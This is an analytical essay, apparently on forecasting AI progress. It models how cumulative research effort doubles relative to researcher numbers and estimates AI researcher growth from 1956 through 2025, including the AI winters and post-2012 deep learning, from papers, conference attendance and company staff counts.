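Between any two dates, the number of times cumulative effort R doubles equals the number of times the number of researchers r doubles, minus the number of times G doubles. The proof assumes nothing about growth between those dates, so only the values of r and G at the start and end matter. If G is the same at both dates, R and r have doubled the same number of times, even if growth sped up or slowed down in between.

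Cumulative research effort R lags permanently behind the number of researchers r only if a surge permanently raises the growth rate. When a field moves from steady growth at 4% to steady growth at 20%, G, the growth rate of R, rises fivefold, and R doubles 2.3 fewer times than r over the transition. If r instead doubles overnight and then grows at its old rate, G jumps and gradually returns to its old value, and R eventually becomes twice as large as it would have been.

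The number of times cumulative research effort R has doubled by a given date still depends on the path of researcher numbers r, because the path affects G1, the final growth rate of R in the identity. Consider two fields that begin in steady growth at 5%. In one, researcher numbers grow at a continuous rate of 20% a year for ten years and then stay constant for twenty. In the other, they stay constant for twenty years and then grow at the same 20% rate for ten. In both fields, researcher numbers grow 7.4-fold, which is 2.9 doublings of r. In the early-growing field, G ends at 3.7% and R has doubled 3.3 times. In the late-growing field, G ends at 10.3% and R has doubled 1.8 times.

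This difference fades if both fields then grow at the same steady rate. The early-growing field's lead stays fixed at 6.4 times the original total while both totals grow. G settles at the same value in both fields, so the identity gives them the same number of doublings since the start. In the long run, a slump in AI research therefore reduces the number of doublings only if it leaves the field with fewer researchers or a lower growth rate.

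The identity also shows how accurately a forecaster needs to know R. Researcher numbers at two dates are easier to estimate than the total research effort before the earlier date, R0, and an error in R0 changes G0. If the true R0 is half the assumed figure, G0 is twice as high, and R afterwards goes through up to one more doubling than forecast.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, faced the same problem when they studied how the cost of 51 products and technologies falls as cumulative production rises. Most of their records begin long after production did. They set the starting total to the first recorded year's production divided by the average growth rate, which is the steady-growth result R = r/g. This total is large for slowly growing products. Milk production grew by 0.8% a year, so its starting total was about 125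 times the first recorded year's production. They described this method as "largely untested". For AI, the uncertainty is smaller if the count begins when the field is young and growing fast, because R0 is then only a few years' worth of work at the rate when the count begins.

Discounting parallel work with the exponent λ changes the first term on the right to λ × log2(r1/r0). If λ = 0.5, a surge in researcher growth from 4% to 20% raises the growth of effective effort from 2% to 10%. Each stage of the adjustment takes twice as long, so G needs about 14 years to reach half its new steady value. The permanent lag is still 2.3 doublings because the ratio of the two growth rates is unchanged.

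### Year-to-year fluctuations

The number of researchers also rises unevenly from one year to the next, and most of this unevenness disappears when the years are added up. In annual terms,

R next year / R this year = (1 − s) × (R this year / R last year) + s × (r next year / r this year),

where s is this year's share of the cumulative total up to the end of the year. The growth of the total is thus a running average, in which each new year's growth in researchers carries a weight of only s. With continuous growth of 10%, s is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. If researcher numbers grow by 20 percentage points more than usual in one year, the growth of R rises by only about two points, and this effect then fades by 9.5% a year.

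Lafond and colleagues put a number on the smoothing. They assumed that production grows at an average rate g with a random shock each year, that the shocks are independent of one another and small, and that the process has run for a long time. Applied to research, with r in place of production and R in place of cumulative production, their result is

variance of R's yearly growth ≈ variance of r's yearly growth × tanh(g/2).

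The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), is close to x when x is small, so the factor is close to g/2 when g is small. They derived the factor by approximating a complicated integral, but the running average gives the same expression. If an average puts weight s on each new independent shock, its variance is s/(2 − s) times the variance of the shocks. With s = 1 − e^(−g), this ratio is exactly tanh(g/2).

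At 10% growth, the factor is 0.05, so the growth rate of cumulative effort, R, has 5% of the variance of researcher growth and 22% of its standard deviation. If yearly researcher growth typically differs from its average by ten percentage points, the growth rate of R typically differs from its average by 2.2 points. Smoothing is stronger in slowly growing fields, where each year's effort is a smaller share of the total. The ratio of standard deviations is 14% at 4% growth and 32% at 20% growth.

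Lafond and colleagues compared the formula with their 51 records and judged that it predicted the fluctuations fairly well, though it can be some way off for individual products. Production of primary aluminum grew by an average of 8.8% a year over 39 years, with a standard deviation of 25.6 points. From this, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 5.4 points for growth in cumulative production, but the actual figure was 4.0. For solar panels, whose production grew by about 32% a year, it predicts 8.0 points, but the actual figure was 13.3. The records came from earlier studies of falling costs, so they are not a representative sample of industries, and none of them is a count of researchers.

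The formula assumes independent shocks, which is its weak point when applied to AI research. Zadourian (2024), in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance*, describes accumulation as a low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations and lets slow ones through, and notes that real production involves correlated shocks. In research funding, a bad year often follows another bad year. If 80% of each year's departure from average growth carries over into the next, then at 10% growth 56% of the standard deviation passes through to R, instead of 22%. An AI winter that lasts several years therefore slows the doublings far more than a single bad year of the same depth.

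Cumulative research effort, R, smooths out year-to-year changes in hiring, so its doublings can come at almost regular intervals even when hiring is erratic. The smoothing also makes the growth rate of R a poor early indicator of a change in researcher growth, g, because a lasting change in g at first affects R's growth rate no more than an ordinary good or bad year does.

### When old research loses value

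In all of these calculations, work done in 1960 counts for as much in R as work done last year. Research can lose its value, for example when a field abandons the methods that it developed earlier. Zadourian treats the same problem for capital stocks, where machines wear out. In her model a constant share d of the stock disappears each year and new investment adds to what is left. If R behaves like this, it changes at the rate

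dR/dt = r − d × R.

G, the growth rate of R, is now r/R − d instead of r/R. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

dG/dt = (G + d) × (g − G).

The resting point is still G = g. The steady total is smaller, r/(g + d) instead of r/g, but it doubles at the same pace, so a forecaster who assumes constant growth can leave d out.

When researcher growth changes, the gap between R/r and its steady value closes at the rate g + d instead of g, because older work is gradually lost from the total and recent work makes up more of it. If researcher growth jumps from 4% to 20% and d is 10% a year, G reaches 10% in 2.8 years and 18% in 9.2 years, compared with 6.9 and 17.9 years when d is zero. The permanent lag falls from 2.3 doublings to log2(0.30/0.14), or 1.1.

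For the same reason, depreciation makes yearly fluctuations affect the stock's growth more strongly. Zadourian showed that the smoothing factor is approximately tanh((g + d)/2) when d is small. At 10% growth and 10% depreciation this is 0.10, twice the value without depreciation. She called it counterintuitive that depreciation makes the stock grow less but its growth vary more.

Depreciation matters most when the number of researchers isn't growing. If the number stays constant, R levels off at r/d, where each year's new work only replaces what the field loses. After steady growth of 11% a year and with d at 10%, R doubles only once more, whereas without depreciation it would keep doubling forever at an ever slower pace. If the number of researchers instead shrinks by 5% a year after that growth, R rises by about 35% over eight years and then falls.

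If R drops by half and then recovers, it passes through the same doubling twice, and a forecaster must decide whether to count the second passage as a new trial. Counting it would mean that a field gets new chances of AGI by losing knowledge and relearning it. Davidson's model avoids this question because cumulative researcher-years cannot fall. His alternative count, based on the computing power used to train the largest AI system, suggests one solution, since it adds a trial only when a system uses more computing power than any before it. If a forecaster likewise counts only new highs in R, neither the decline nor the recovery adds trials until R passes its earlier peak.

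## Growth of AI research from 1956 to 2011, including the two AI winters

Applying these results to AI requires knowing how many people did AI research each year, but no such series exists for the decades before deep learning took off in about 2012. Davidson found head counts for single years, conference attendance figures and counts of papers, but no source that directly gave the growth in researcher numbers, r. Historians have added society membership and an account of funding. These are all proxies for r, and they can move in opposite directions during a boom or a winter.

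### What the proxies measure

The number of papers equals the number of researchers times the average number of papers each publishes. If papers grow by 11.4% a year and output per researcher rises by 2% a year, the number of researchers grows by only 9.2%. Paper counts also rise when a database adds journals, and they leave out work that companies and armed forces don't publish.

A count of distinct authors does not reflect how much each person publishes, so a student who helped with one paper and then left the field counts as much as someone who works on AI full time. The count also rises if teams start listing more of their members as authors.

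Conference attendance includes salespeople, recruiters and managers as well as researchers, and it depends on conference schedules. According to Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held no conference in 1981 or 1985 because it skipped years when the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met in North America. Attendance at AAAI alone therefore drops to zero twice during a boom.

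Society membership is steadier, but people can join out of curiosity or move to a rival society. The longest-running American group was SIGART, the special interest group on AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). AI researchers founded AAAI in 1979, and it eventually took over as the center of the field.

Funding can change without any change in the number of people working on AI. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that early AI researchers relied on large and expensive computers, so a smaller grant could mean an older machine and the same staff. His *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) adds that a shortage of AI specialists drove up wages in the 1980s, so some of the new money went to paying the same people more.

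### Davidson's growth estimates

Davidson's list draws on Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report; the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries; the philosopher Toby Ord; and the Chinese technology company Tencent.

| What it counts | Source cited by Davidson | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed AI papers | AI Index 2019 | Last 20 years | 11.4% |
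| All AI publications | OECD | 1980–2019 | 9% |
| All AI publications | OECD | Last 10 years | 3% |
| AI researchers | Ord, unpublished article | Not given | Between 3% and 12% |
| Researchers who published, 22,400 in 2019 | A count for 2019 | 1956–2019, assuming 10 researchers in 1956 | 13% |
| Researchers in the technology industry, 200,000 in 2017 | Tencent | 1956–2017, assuming 10 researchers in 1956 | 17% |
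| Attendance at the largest conferences | Not named | 2011–2018 | 21% |

Davidson's rates of 13% and 17% are the constant annual growth rates that lead from ten researchers in 1956 to the later counts. Going from 10 to 22,400 in 63 years requires annual growth of (22,400/10)^(1/63) − 1, or 13.0%. Going from 10 to 200,000 in the 61 years to 2017 requires 17.6%. His 17% fits a period of 63 years, so he may have used 2019 as the end date for both.

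These rates also depend on the guess that ten people were doing AI research in 1956, a common figure for attendance at the Dartmouth workshop. If there were 20, the growth to 22,400 is 11.8% a year, and if there were 100, it is 9.0%. The later counts differ ninefold because they define a researcher differently, but over six decades that difference changes the growth rate by less than five percentage points. A more serious problem is that neither calculation uses the same definition at both ends. One compares scientists at a small workshop with authors of papers, and the other compares them with industry staff.

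Ord's lower bound of 3% annual growth is hard to reconcile with these counts if it covers the whole history of the field. If the number of AI researchers had grown at that rate to reach 22,400 in 2019, there would already have been about 3,500 in 1956. At his upper bound of 12%, there would have been about 18.

According to the OECD, publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019 but by only 3% a year over the last ten of those years, which implies growth of about 11% a year from 1980 to 2009. The 3% covers nearly the same years as the 21% growth in conference attendance, so at least one of them is a poor guide to researcher numbers after 2011.

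Davidson preferred the AI Index figure of 11.4%, which doesn't require a guess about 1956. But its 20 years begin in about 1999, roughly when attendance at AI conferences reached its lowest point after the 1980s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). The figure therefore leaves out both winters and the boom between them. It may also overstate growth slightly if it is a simple average of yearly rates. For example, if the number of papers rises by 30% one year and falls by 7% the next, the average is 11.5%, but the number has grown by only 10.0% a year.

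### Early growth and the ALPAC report

According to Haigh, SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. That implies about 620 members in 1969, three years after the group began. An increase from ten people at Dartmouth in 1956 to 620 members in 1969 is growth of 37% a year. This overstates the growth in researchers, because many members did no AI research, but even if only one member in five did, the number of researchers grew by 21% a year.

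The first large cut in funding followed a 1966 report on machine translation by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel sponsored by the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. The report concluded that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. American funding for machine translation then mostly stopped.

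This cut ended many research projects, but it affected only one application in one country. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) generously funded the main AI laboratories, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, in the 1960s. By one account that Haigh repeats, ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Whether the number of researchers fell at all depends on whether a forecaster counts translation as AI. Counting it raises the number before 1966 and so lowers the growth rate afterwards.

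Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. The phrase "artificial intelligence" stopped becoming more common for a few years in the mid-1960s but had recovered by 1970. Histories of AI usually describe the mid-1960s as a golden age, so the amount of writing about AI did not track funding, and neither measures the number of researchers.

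### Growth through the cuts of the 1970s

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. According to Haigh, the council wanted his report to justify withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI center in the country. Lighthill supported computer studies of the brain and practical work on industrial automation, but opposed funding ambitious attempts to combine the two in a science of machine intelligence. By the usual account, British support for AI then collapsed, and the field survived at only a few universities until the government put new money into it in 1983.

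Funding also tightened in the United States, for reasons that went beyond AI. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its grants. Haigh doubts that anyone has shown whether, or how much, Lighthill's report contributed to cuts outside Britain.

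The available counts of people grew rapidly through these years.

| Count | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGART members | About 620 in 1969 | 1,241 in 1973 | 19% |
| SIGART members | 1,241 in 1973 | 3,500 in mid-1978 | 21–23% |
| Dartmouth participants, then people registered for IJCAI | 10 in 1956 | Nearly 1,000 in 1977 | 25% |
| US bachelor's degrees in computer science | 2,388 in 1970–71 | 15,121 in 1980–81 | 20% |

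SIGART grew slightly faster after the Lighthill report than before it. Between 1969 and 1978 its membership rose more than fivefold, while ACM's overall membership rose by less than half. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Computer science was growing about as fast as SIGART, and that growth supplied many of the people who could join.

Haigh attributes the common memory of a winter to where the cuts fell. DARPA's large contracts had gone to a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many other universities, which had no such contracts to lose.

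SIGART membership is weaker evidence about full-time research. A few years later, the group's bulletin described American AI as a handful of large sites, many smaller ones, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. If most of the new members came from other fields, membership could have nearly tripled while researcher-years hardly changed. Haigh offers his figures as a first step and only suspects that counts of researchers, students and papers would show the same growth. However, IJCAI registrations suggest that much of the growth was real, because attending a research conference takes more commitment than paying for a membership.

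Senator still describes the mid-1970s to 1980 as an AI winter, citing the Lighthill report and the failure of logic-based methods to handle real-world problems. His account and Haigh's are compatible if "winter" refers to funding and expectations. Research in Britain almost certainly shrank, and the leading American laboratories may have shrunk too. But the number of researchers worldwide probably kept growing, perhaps by as much as 20% a year.

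### The expert-systems boom

The boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The best known, XCON, turned customers' orders for computers into detailed plans for building them. Its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Governments started their own programs after Japan announced its Fifth Generation computing project. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and Britain and the European Community also started programs. According to Senator, companies were investing about $1 billion a year by 1985.

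Researcher numbers almost certainly rose as well, but attendance figures exaggerate the rise. Bruce Buchanan, a founding member of AAAI who became its secretary-treasurer in 1986, recalled in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (2005) that the boom increased attendance at the national conferences and brought substantial income. Much of that money came from trade shows and magazine advertising, and the people who came to sell software or look for staff were not adding to cumulative research effort. R. Haigh writes that by 1984 the AAAI conference was starting to feel like a trade show, and that anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could find a well-paid job.

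Senator's counts of conference papers show much less growth. The first AAAI conference, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in the title. There were nine in 1982, six in 1983 and two in 1984, when investment was still rising. These counts miss the many papers that described expert systems without using the term in the title, and they depend on how many papers the organizers accepted. Even so, much of the new money paid for building and selling systems rather than for publishable research.

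A forecaster also has to decide which employees count as researchers. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff just to maintain its expert systems and their rules. Some had probably learned AI at university, but their work was closer to software maintenance than to research. Counting such staff makes r rise more steeply in the boom and fall further when companies close their AI groups.

### The contraction after 1986

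At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle, the best-known project in its Strategic Computing program. Companies found that expert systems needed new experts to maintain them, and the market collapsed. According to Haigh, the two-decade slump that followed was the real AI winter.

Attendance figures suggest the weakest growth. Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986, reached its lowest point in about 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. If attendance had tracked researcher numbers, r would have had no net growth for about 25 years. But the 1986 peak included the trade-show visitors, so part of the drop was the loss of people who had never done research.

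Industrial AI did shrink. In 1989 AAAI started Innovative Applications of AI, a separate conference for AI systems already in use. Senator counts 30 papers in its first year, 22 in 1990 and 16 in 1993, recovering to 18 by 1996. These are small numbers from one American conference, but they fit the accounts of failed start-ups and companies that closed their AI groups.

Universities changed more slowly. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that large numbers of established AI professors moved to other areas of computer science. Grants became harder to win, which left fewer places for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. A shortage of new entrants slows a field's growth long before it reduces the number of researchers, because those already in the field keep working. Three years after the market began to collapse, the organizers of AAAI's 1990 conference reported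 "continuing growth of research activity" and more submissions, and assembled their largest program committee so far. However, conference organizers have reasons to sound optimistic, and researchers may submit more papers when jobs are scarce.

Most accounts of this winter describe the United States and Britain. Haigh notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He expects historians will have to revise the story as they study more countries.

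Worldwide paper counts make a complete stall in AI research from 1987 to 1999 look unlikely. If papers grew by 11.4% a year from 1999 to 2009, as the AI Index average suggests, the OECD figures imply that they grew by about 11% a year from 1980 to 1999, or about sevenfold. If they had stopped growing in 1987, all of this increase would have had to happen in seven years, at about 33% a year. That is about one and a half times as fast as SIGART grew in the 1970s. This calculation is rough, and it combines two sources that may define AI differently.

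Most plausibly, the number of people working on AI in industry fell, academic research in the United States and Britain grew slowly or stalled, and the worldwide total kept growing, but more slowly than in the 1970s. Nobody has measured the worldwide slowdown, and the evidence would also fit a few flat years within the period.

### Research under other names

At a AAAI panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case for AI in which start-ups fail, government money disappears and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." According to Senator, researchers did this during AI winters, replacing "artificial intelligence" in their funding proposals with "machine intelligence", "decision support" or "optimization". The founders of AAAI had considered other names in 1979 because, as Buchanan recalls, the term was controversial among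 AI researchers.

Some of this research had never been called AI. In the 1970s ARPA classed its speech recognition program as AI, but IBM, which had a group working on the same problem using statistics from large amounts of text, did not consider that work AI. By 1984 the group's system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and by about 1992 statistical methods like the group's had replaced handwritten rules in much of language processing.

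Neural networks had a similar history. Mainstream AI had dropped them by the 1970s, so the people who revived them worked mostly in psychology, physics and engineering. Bell Labs researchers trained networks to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 NCR built the technology into its check-reading machines. Neural network researchers had their own conference, now called NeurIPS, from 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than AAAI's. Conferences on data mining, robotics and computer vision also drew researchers away from the two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, so counting only those two misses many researchers. As late as 2011, the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its program committee and found few who were interested.

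If researchers stop calling their work AI during an AI winter and resume afterward, counts based on the label make the winter look deeper and the recovery faster. Suppose that 1,000 people did AI research in 1987, whatever they called it, and that their number grew by 5% a year. If the share who called their work AI fell from 90% to 45% by 1999, the labeled count would drop from 900 to 808, while the true number rose to 1,796. If the share then returned to 90% over the next 12 years, the labeled count would grow by 11.2% a year, more than twice the true rate.

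Davidson's preferred figure of 11.4% covers many of the years when the label was coming back into use. The same error would affect it if the AI Index classified papers by their authors' own descriptions, but sorting them by content would largely avoid the problem.

Broadening the definition of AI solves this only if the forecaster uses the broader definition for every year. Pattern recognition was already a distinct research community in the 1950s and 1960s, so counting neural network researchers in the 1990s means counting those earlier researchers too. The definition affects the number of doublings only if the ratio between the broader group and the narrower one changes over time.

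A forecaster could instead count only people trying to build machines with general intelligence. By that standard, the winter may have been deeper than it appears from attendance figures. In 1991 Rodney Brooks, who later headed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." He saw researchers retreating into specialized subproblems. But neural networks and statistical methods developed through work on several of those subproblems, including speech recognition and reading handwriting. Leaving them out would exclude much of the work that led to deep learning from R, while a count based on the AI label in the 1980s would include thousands of hours spent writing rules for expert systems.

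## Growth of AI research since 2012

Neural networks became the central method of AI research soon after 2012. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, began to outperform older methods at recognizing images and speech, and students and companies moved into the field. Attendance at NeurIPS, the main neural network conference, grew 11% a year from 2010 to 2012, from 1,354 to 1,676, and then 37% a year to reach 8,008 in 2017 (NeurIPS, 2025).

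Records for this period are far better than those for earlier decades, but nobody publishes a yearly count of AI researchers. The researcher growth rate, g, still has to be estimated from papers, submissions, attendance, authors and company staff, which give values from 5% to 78% a year.

### The available series

The broadest count comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Davidson took his 11.4% from an earlier edition. The number of AI papers in computer science rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, or 8.8% a year. In 2024, AI made up 40.9% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex, the open research catalog used for the count.

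The number of papers at the leading conferences grew much faster. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted accepted papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (machine learning), CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing). The total grew from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, or 29.9% a year. NeurIPS and ICML each grew by 29–30% a year, CVPR by 18% and ICLR by 44%.

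Submissions to NeurIPS grew more slowly than accepted papers. They rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or 17.9% a year, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Accepted papers rose by 22.7% a year over the same period because the acceptance rate increased from about 20% to 24.5%. CVPR received 16,092 submissions in 2026, more than twice as many as five years earlier, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

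The main conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had a total attendance of 101,120 in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS, 11,040 at ICLR, 8,000 at ICML and 6,290 at AAAI. Totals since the pandemic include online participants, and ICML's attendance jumped in 2021, when the conference was entirely virtual.

*Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) reported 194 distinct authors in 2000 and nearly 54,000 in 2019. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts OpenAI's staff at about 300 in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each grew more than threefold in that time.

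| What it counts | Source | Period | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in computer science | Stanford HAI | 2013–2024 | 102,000 | 258,000 | 8.8% |
| Conference papers among these | Stanford HAI | 2013–2024 | About 37,000 | 62,000 | 4.7% |
| Accepted papers, five conferences | Khanbayov and Kurban | 2017–2025 | 2,445 | 19,800 | 29.9% |
| Submissions to NeurIPS | NeurIPS | 2020–2025 | 9,467 | 21,575 | 17.9% |
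| Submissions to CVPR | Computer Vision Foundation | 2021–2026 | Under 8,050 | 16,092 | Over 14.9% |
| Attendance at NeurIPS | NeurIPS | 2012–2017 | 1,676 | 8,008 | 36.7% |
| Attendance at NeurIPS | NeurIPS, Stanford HAI | 2017–2025 | 8,008 | 26,380 | 16.1% |
| Authors found by keyword search | Shirouyeh and colleagues | 2000–2019 | 194 | Nearly 54,000 | 34% |
| Employees of OpenAI | 80,000 Hours | 2021–March 2025 | 300 | 3,000 | About 78% |
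| Employees of Anthropic and of Google DeepMind | 80,000 Hours | 2021–March 2025 | Not given | More than three times the start | Over 32% |

The growth rates for company staff assume a four-year period. If OpenAI had 300 employees at the start of 2021, its staff grew 73% a year, and if it reached that number only at the end of 2021, its staff grew about 100% a year.

### Growth since 2023

Growth in the total number of papers slowed to 6.3% in 2024, the latest year that Stanford HAI reports, from an average of about 9% a year between 2013 and 2023.

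The growth rate of accepted papers at the five large conferences has roughly held, at 30.6% a year from 2017 to 2023 and 27.8% a year from 2023 to 2025. Within that period, growth slowed from 49% a year in 2017 to 2019 to 17% in 2019 to 2022, then rose to 31% in 2022 to 2025, still below the rate of the late 2010s. The acceleration that Khanbayov and Kurban describe from 2022 onward is therefore a recovery from a slower spell. They also point out that a single year's increase now exceeds the 2017 total, but this eventually happens with any quantity that grows by a constant percentage.

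Growth in submissions to AI conferences has sped up. FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026*, a trade-press article, puts submissions to the 2024 conference at over 15,000, which implies that submissions grew by at least 12% a year from 2020 to 2024 and then by up to 44% in 2025. Submissions to CVPR rose by 24% in 2026, also faster than their average over the previous few years. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (root, 2025), a user's post on a peer-review forum, gives an unofficial count of 19,797 submissions to ICLR 2026, nearly as many as NeurIPS received in 2025.

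Submissions can increase without more researchers, because software that drafts text and code lets the same people submit more often. In 2026 the organizers of the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting new results, decided to ask for evidence of substantial human engagement for 123 submissions, or 12.7% (NeurIPS, 2026). That share probably doesn't apply to the main track, since an opinion piece is easier to generate than a set of experiments. But it does suggest that paper counts have become a worse guide to researcher numbers since 2023, the period when forecasters would most like to know whether g has changed.

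The next NeurIPS figures will also be hard to interpret. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the China Computer Federation called for a boycott in March 2026 because the conference's handbook excluded institutions under US sanctions. NeurIPS apologized and changed the text, but the China Association for Science and Technology still stopped accepting applications to fund scholars' attendance. China produced 17.8% of AI papers in 2024, so a lasting boycott could noticeably cut submissions without any researcher leaving the field. The December conference will run in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, and the extra sites could raise attendance.

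Most likely, the broad field has grown a little more slowly since 2023, while the machine-learning community around the top conferences has kept growing at the same pace. None of these series can show whether growth in the number of people in that community has accelerated, and the staff figures stop in early 2025.

### Why the series disagree

Much of the gap between 9% and 30% comes from the leading conferences taking a larger share of all papers. In Stanford HAI's data, conference papers fell from 36.6% of AI publications in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, so their number grew by only about 4.7% a year, from roughly 37,000 to 62,000. The 2024 figure may still rise, because databases often list a paper as a preprint before they record where it appeared. If the number of conference papers grew steadily, the five conferences published about 5% of them in 2017 and 23% in 2024. They accepted more papers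 and probably attracted work that would once have gone to smaller meetings. The 30% growth rate reflects the rising popularity of these five conferences and overstates the growth in researchers.

The number of researchers equals the number of papers times the average number of authors per paper, divided by the average number of papers per researcher. The average AI paper had about two authors in 2000 and about four by the late 2010s, according to Shirouyeh and colleagues, an increase of about 3.7% a year. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also found that teams grew steadily from 2005 to 2020, at both universities and companies.

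In the broad field, the number of papers grew by 8.8% a year and the average team size by 3.7%. If each researcher kept signing the same number of papers, the number of researchers grew by 12.8% a year. If larger teams only meant that each person signed more papers, it grew by 8.8%. The number of researchers therefore grew by between 9% and 13% a year, unless papers signed per person rose faster than team size.

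Databases also differ in what they include. Stanford HAI has used OpenAlex only since 2025, so its current series does not continue the one behind Davidson's 11.4%. The current series covers papers in English and uses software to sort them by title and abstract. The software classifies a broad range of papers as AI. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 106,622 papers published at 13 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024, less than half the number Stanford HAI counts for 2024 alone.

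The difference is even larger for counts of people. The company Zeki, whose data Stanford HAI uses for its talent figures, identifies 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025 and about 523,000 in the 21 countries listed, which do not include China. Comparing the larger number with Davidson's 22,400 published researchers in 2019 gives a growth rate of 69% a year, but most of that increase comes from the change of definition.

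Many of the new papers apply AI to other subjects. AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025, according to the United Nations University's summary of the AI Index. A biology paper that uses a standard image classifier to count cells adds to such figures but does little to bring AGI closer. The count of 258,000 papers excludes most of this work because it covers only computer science, though it still includes many applications written by computer scientists.

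### Newcomers and experience

Fast growth also makes the average researcher newer to the field. If nobody ever left a field that grew by 9% a year, 35% of its researchers would have joined within the past five years. At 25% growth, the share would be 67%.

If newcomers do half as much useful work as everyone else in their first five years, then raising annual growth in the number of researchers from 9% to 25% lowers average output per person by about 20% over the next five years. Effective effort grows by about 20% a year during that period. After that, the mix of new and experienced people stops changing and effective effort grows at the full 25%, so inexperience only delays the benefit of a surge. Growth would stay below 25% only if each generation of recruits were less able than the one before, for instance because the most talented people had already joined. That would work like the exponent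 λ, which discounts parallel work.

Many people included in author counts barely take part in AI research. Shirouyeh and colleagues studied authors who first published between 2006 and 2010. Those whose citation records later rose fastest had published an average of 2.8 papers in their first five years. The rest averaged 1.25, and most commonly published one. The data include only papers that matched the search, so some of these people may have written others. Even so, the share of authors with a single paper probably rises during a boom, which would make author counts grow faster than research effort.

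### The increase from 194 to 54,000 authors

The author count from Shirouyeh and colleagues is badly flawed. It grows 34% a year from 2000 to 2019, which is eight doublings, compared with three at Davidson's 11.4%. The starting figure in 2000 is too low to be a credible head count, since nearly 1,000 people had already registered for the IJCAI conference in 1977.

The data came from a search of Scopus, a large commercial database of publications, for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning". The search would miss a paper on speech recognition or robot navigation that used none of these phrases. It found 91 papers from 2000 and over 16,000 from 2019. That is growth of 31% a year, so larger teams account for only a small part of the 34% annual growth.

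If the number of AI papers grew by 11.4% a year, it rose about eightfold over those 19 years, while the number of papers matching the search rose about 176-fold. The share of AI papers that matched the search would then have increased about 23-fold, for example from 4% to 90%. Some of that increase could come from Scopus adding journals and conference proceedings, but most of it probably comes from wider use of the three phrases, as "artificial intelligence" came back into favor and "machine learning" became a common label. The dataset suited its original purpose of predicting which junior scientists would become influential. It is close to useless for measuring g, even though a count of people over two decades looks like the most direct evidence available.

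### The whole field or the frontier laboratories

Most AI researchers don't work on the most capable systems. Stanford HAI analyzed 95 notable AI models from 2025, using a list by Epoch AI. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Liang and colleagues found the same split between companies and universities in an earlier set of highly cited models. In 2022, company teams produced 25 models that were the best of their kind when published, and university teams produced two. Yet universities produced 68% of AI papers in 2024, and companies 11.5%.

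Probably a few thousand people build frontier systems, and their number has grown much faster than the field as a whole. How much faster is uncertain because the figures from 80,000 Hours cover all employees, including the sales, support and product design staff OpenAI needed after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the group truly advancing AI capabilities is hard to define. Company growth also includes researchers who moved from universities or rival laboratories and so did not add to the size of the field. These three companies are the natural ones to examine because they succeeded, but a fair average would include laboratories that shrank or closed.

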